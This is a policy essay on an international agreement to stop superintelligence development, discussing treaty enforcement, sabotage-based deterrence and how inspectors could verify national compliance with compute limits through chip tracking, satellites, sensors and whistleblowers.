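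A year's notice also offers little protection against a country that cheats, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI limit in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would deter withdrawal, but they would also tempt each side to use its own first in a crisis, and would give hackers a valuable target.

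### Holdouts and the use of force

If a country refused to join, members would normally not sell it AI chips or the machines to make them. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the chips in many cars and most phones. Trade sanctions and visa bans could follow.

If other measures failed and there was credible evidence that a country was building superintelligence, the MIRI draft would allow members to sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The attackers would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and when they would stop, and they couldn't annex territory. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against measured attacks.

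That last promise is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The clause would also alarm Taiwan's government, since it could give Beijing a legal excuse to attack chip factories there. China and the United States would review by consensus whether each attack had been justified, so either could block a finding against itself.

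*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on threats of this kind without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spies and cyberattacks and moving up to strikes on data centres or power plants. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They think this already roughly describes the relationship between the great powers, and they want governments to make it more stable by communicating clearly about escalation and building data centres far from cities.

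The two-state game described earlier shows why the threat of sabotage might work. A state gets 4 if it builds alone and 3 if both states hold back. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability q and leaves the builder with 1. Building alone is then worth 4 − 3q on average, which is less than 3 when q is above a third. A believable threat could therefore support restraint even between governments that don't fear AI.

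But the threat of sabotage has to be believable, and the rival has to know what would trigger it. Nuclear deterrence can rely on an unmistakable event, such as a missile launch, but AI development has no equivalent. Beijing might see a bid for domination in a training run that Washington considered ordinary. Saboteurs would also have fewer targets if progress came mainly from better software, and they couldn't destroy model weights that the developer had already copied elsewhere. Attacking a nuclear power's most valuable data centres could start the kind of war the threat is meant to prevent.

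Sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement, though the possibility of it probably helps one by making cheating less attractive. With an agreed threshold, both sides know what counts as a violation. The United States, China and their suppliers could jointly refuse to sell chips to smaller holdouts, which would probably work for years without violence.

### Objections

**Sovereignty.** Governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to sites that hold trade secrets and sometimes military secrets. They have accepted similar inspections of missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and the MIRI draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Smaller countries have a more serious complaint, which is that the United States and China could amend the agreement between themselves and everyone else would have to accept the changes or leave. India has long rejected the Nuclear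 Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and could easily object to this agreement for the same reason. Adding members to the governing council would help, but each new member would also have a veto.

**Concentration of power.** Officials who can track every large cluster and question AI researchers could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Only people who think such a system is possible soon will find this persuasive. Others would need firm limits on what inspectors may collect and how long their powers last before they could accept the agreement. The research ban would also face a challenge in American courts, which have never settled whether the government may keep privately developed nuclear information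 secret.

**Lost benefits.** A halt lasting decades could delay new medicines and leave everyone poorer than otherwise. People could still use existing models and develop narrow ones, which would preserve many of AI's benefits, but nobody knows how much of its future value would come from the prohibited systems. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they think the risk of extinction is at least 10 percent. A government that put the risk at 0.1 percent might reasonably refuse, or might prefer the 10^27 limit, which would sacrifice much less at first.

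**China's domestic politics.** *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions, which China's political system doesn't allow. Local officials may also protect companies that bring investment and prestige. During Beijing's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and this changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

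China's regulation of civilian nuclear power is a better model. The regulators aren't independent of the Communist Party, but they are technically competent, and the IAEA inspects some of the country's nuclear facilities. An AI agreement could likewise require results that outsiders can check and let Beijing decide which officials produce them. Inspection teams from the central government would help against local officials who shield companies, but not if the central government itself decided to cheat. Cheating becomes more tempting as China makes better chips and has less to lose from being cut off, so the agreement would need to offer Beijing something it would still want after it no longer needed Nvidia.

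## Could each side check that the other was complying?

A government that stops its own companies needs some confidence that its rival has done the same. Inspectors can watch the data centres they know about and could follow new chips out of the few factories that make them. But nobody has a reliable way to find a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips to permitted uses, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a banned training run in a monitored data centre and a 40 percent chance of finding a secret data centre. The government will build a secret data centre, and its chance of being caught will be 40 percent. For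 this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), judge any scheme by its weakest part.

### Keeping monitored chips to permitted uses

Nobody can tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. Inspectors would therefore have to compare what the owner declares with physical evidence, roughly as follows:

1. The developer declares every large job, including its code and data, and saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training.
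2. Inspectors choose random stretches of the training and re-run them on chips they trust. Starting from one saved copy, they should arrive at approximately the next.
3. Inspectors add up the chip time that all the declared jobs should have taken. They compare it with the total implied by power meters and other sensors at the site.

A developer that honestly declared its legal jobs but hid a banned one would pass the second step. It should fail the third, because the declared jobs would seem too slow or the chips would use too much electricity. Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data that chips send one another, would provide a separate check.

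These measurements would have to be very precise to enforce a low limit. An H100 using 8-bit numbers at half its rated speed, as assumed in the last section, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors who could account for only 96 percent of them might miss a whole banned run. To rule out such a run in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99.6 percent.

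Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger violations, involving thousands of chips over several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twenty times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Smaller jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error and go undetected. A developer might also invent records of a training run that never happened to account for chip time it had spent on something else, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this.

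Software can help tell AI training from other computing work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against an owner trying to disguise the training.

Koopmanschap and Barten still consider this task solvable now, because inspectors who can't establish what some chips are doing could insist on switching them off. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. These views can both be right, because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work. An agreement could therefore start before the tools for verifying computation were ready, if both countries were willing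 to leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

### Bringing every new chip under monitoring

The MIRI draft requires tracking chips from the factory, so inspectors would follow each one through testing, packaging and installation. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then check random samples until the chips are destroyed. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips work, since the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly filled a site with dummies.

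Koopmanschap and Barten think this is practical because there are so few suppliers. Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips finer than 14 nanometres.

But some of those suppliers are Chinese. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 73,000 H100s a month. If one month's output went missing and ran at half its rated speed, it could perform 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the two more permissive drafts, in about five months. So inspectors would need permanent access to SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese packaging plants.

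Tracking doesn't become much harder as the compute threshold falls, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Theft in transit becomes a bigger problem, since fewer stolen chips would be enough to break the agreement, but it remains manageable. A secret factory for advanced AI chips isn't feasible today. Even if simpler chips became dangerous later, a factory making them would be larger and easier to find than the data centre using them.

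### Finding chips that are already hidden

If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. They could start with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, proposes collecting several years of these records from chip and server makers. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records.

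Epoch AI has done a public version of this search. It has located data centres that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It looked only for large sites and used public sources such as building permits and satellite images, so governments could do better. Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

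Smuggled chips are a particular problem, because the records may show only a sale to a front company in another country. Beijing could order the owners to declare them, but Washington would have trouble confirming that every owner had.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must shed as much heat. It fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. Smaller sites look more ordinary. The last column of the table uses the same speed as before, 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, so 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 31.5 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

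| Hidden H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Training possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for the building's size | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |

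Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts. They base this on one public test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. This is weak evidence for an exact boundary, and intelligence agencies may be able to see smaller sites.

In a year, a site just small enough to escape detection by satellite could use more than 300 times as much compute as the MIRI limit allows, and about five times as much as Epoch estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. Even 100 hidden chips would be enough to break the limit, so satellite monitoring does very little to enforce it.

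Satellites are more useful for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Breaking that limit within a year takes about 30,000 H100s, as noted earlier, and satellites should find an undisguised site of that size. But this advantage wouldn't last if governments cut the limit to a third of its level each year to keep up with better training methods. After about a year, 10,000 H100s could break it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, adds that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same power supply can support ever more computation.

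Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks as the threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to recognise and there are many more buildings to check. They cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Electricity records narrow the search a little, because data centres draw power steadily day and night and most offices don't. But cold-storage warehouses, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The MIRI draft suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

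### Deliberate hiding

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only with great difficulty, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Mines and man-made caverns would be easier places to hide them, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, because nobody would notice the deliveries or the staff coming and going.

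The state could also avoid the electricity grid. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for well over 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. A site at the upper end could exceed even the 10^27 limit within months.

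Either side might also cheat by spreading training over many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. In one such project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so anyone monitoring the network would have little to detect. It isn't clear whether this method can produce frontier models.

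People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends copying the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also recommends offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to an engineer in China. But whistleblowing is less likely at a small site, because it employs few people and a government can choose the ones it trusts most.

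Inspectors who received a tip would need the right to follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, and the state cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one, so it is hard to know whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

### What exists today and what would take years

| Method | Main use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
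| On-site inspectors | Watching known sites and factories | Available now |
| Satellite images | Finding large sites | Available now, unreliable below 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Finding secret projects | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Chip register and tracking | Following new chips | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Network taps and power sensors | Checking what chips are doing | From several months to a few years |
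| Re-running declared training | Checking developers' records | Needs research |
| New monitoring circuits inside chips | Measuring computation directly | About five to eight years |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. The last row of the table adds two estimates he cites: 18 months to four years to develop the circuits, and another four years before enough chips contain them. A coalition might have only 16 to 22 months to bring China in, so new circuits would arrive too late for a first agreement.

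Some chips already have useful security features. The H100 can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed record of what it ran. But the versions Ansari reviewed couldn't yet do this across many chips at once, and frontier training runs use thousands. Such features also have a poor record against attackers. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 weaknesses that were discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

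Devices outside the chip look more promising. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused work, and attach them to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the strongest network taps would require changes to the surrounding hardware and nobody has solved all the problems of interpreting the data. Neither group has tested a complete system against a state trying to defeat it, so "several months" is best read as an estimate for a first version.

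Ansari argues that monitoring equipment only needs to show signs of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, and doesn't have to be impossible to break. A state laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical and leave evidence. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

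### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector with enough access to catch a violation may also be able to steal a model. The weights and training methods of a frontier model are worth billions of dollars, and armed forces use AI on data they would not show a rival.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. It would work like this:

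1. While a job runs, equipment at the developer's site calculates a short code from the program, the data and the results. The code doesn't reveal the material, but any change to the material would produce a different code.
2. Inspectors receive only the codes.
3. Later, the developer sends the encrypted material to the neutral data centre, which recalculates the codes to confirm that nobody has altered it.
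4. The data centre runs the inspectors' tests, including some the developer hasn't seen, and releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail".

In a similar design by Baker and colleagues, the inspecting side supplies and protects the chips so it can trust the results. The developer's side controls what leaves the building, and can search departing staff for storage devices and block radio signals.

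*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing government or company secrets. Most of the parts exist, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Anthropic had agreed to help, and nobody has built a US–China system, which would have to withstand two of the world's most capable intelligence services.

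The monitoring devices could themselves be used for spying. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues recommend publishing simple designs for both sides to examine, taking random samples apart, and keeping the devices off the internet. The devices can use older chip technology, so the two countries could manufacture them together. That would be much harder with AI chips, because nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Each government would have to trust the other country's leading chip designer if Washington were to rely on security features in a Huawei chip, or Beijing on those in an Nvidia chip.

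Military sites would remain the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing that equipment. They also suggest studying data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Moving them might protect them from attack, but it would make hidden chips harder to find. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some exposure of this kind when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

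### Limits on research

The research ban in the MIRI draft would also help inspectors, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs and therefore has to hide. Without a ban, scientists could keep publishing improvements until someone could train a dangerous AI system at a site too small for inspectors to find.

Small experiments would be almost impossible to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The other half needed more, and industry researchers say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Developers would therefore often need to test their ideas at full scale, and inspectors would have a better chance of detecting those tests.

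The number of people to watch is also fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most scientists and investors would obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, the yearly gain in compute efficiency would fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.12 or less (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12). Inspectors would then have decades instead of a few years before the limit became unenforceable. The calculation is optimistic, since the remaining researchers might be unusually able and would probably try the best ideas first.

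Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban. He puts most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. At known AI companies, software could review the code and flag forbidden work, so that human inspectors would see only suspicious cases. Inspectors would also check the training code on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, because someone who had secretly invented a better method might want to use it there. This wouldn't help if that person also had a large secret cluster.

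AI systems that can do research would make a ban much harder to enforce. A secret project now needs chips and rare experts, who may talk or attract attention. Once AI can replace those experts, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### With China's consent and without it

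| Question | What Washington could learn without consent | What consent would add |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does China have? | Estimates from foreign sales records and intelligence | A register, with inspectors in Chinese factories |
| Where are they? | Large sites, from satellites | Electricity records, aircraft flights and visits to suspicious buildings |
| What are they computing? | Fragments, from spies and hacking | Power sensors, network taps and re-run training |
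| Is there a secret project? | Tips and intercepted messages | Interviews and short-notice inspections |

Without China's consent, the United States could probably spot a very large new data centre and track the growth of China's total computing power, which would help it judge the size of any American lead. But it couldn't reliably tell whether a known Chinese site was answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Harack and colleagues think that even very capable spies and hackers are unlikely to give one state reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

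A country's consent to monitoring can be useful even if it doesn't allow on-site inspections. American and Soviet arms treaties, from the first SALT agreement onwards, allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with that monitoring. A similar clause for AI would make it a violation to disguise a data centre from satellites, so inspectors who found a disguised one wouldn't have to prove what it was computing.

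China would also have to check on the United States, which would be easier in some ways. American companies announce their largest data centres and file public building permits, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten use a global estimate of data centres that probably misses many in China. The United States would therefore gain more than China from a shared register, and China could reasonably ask for something in return.
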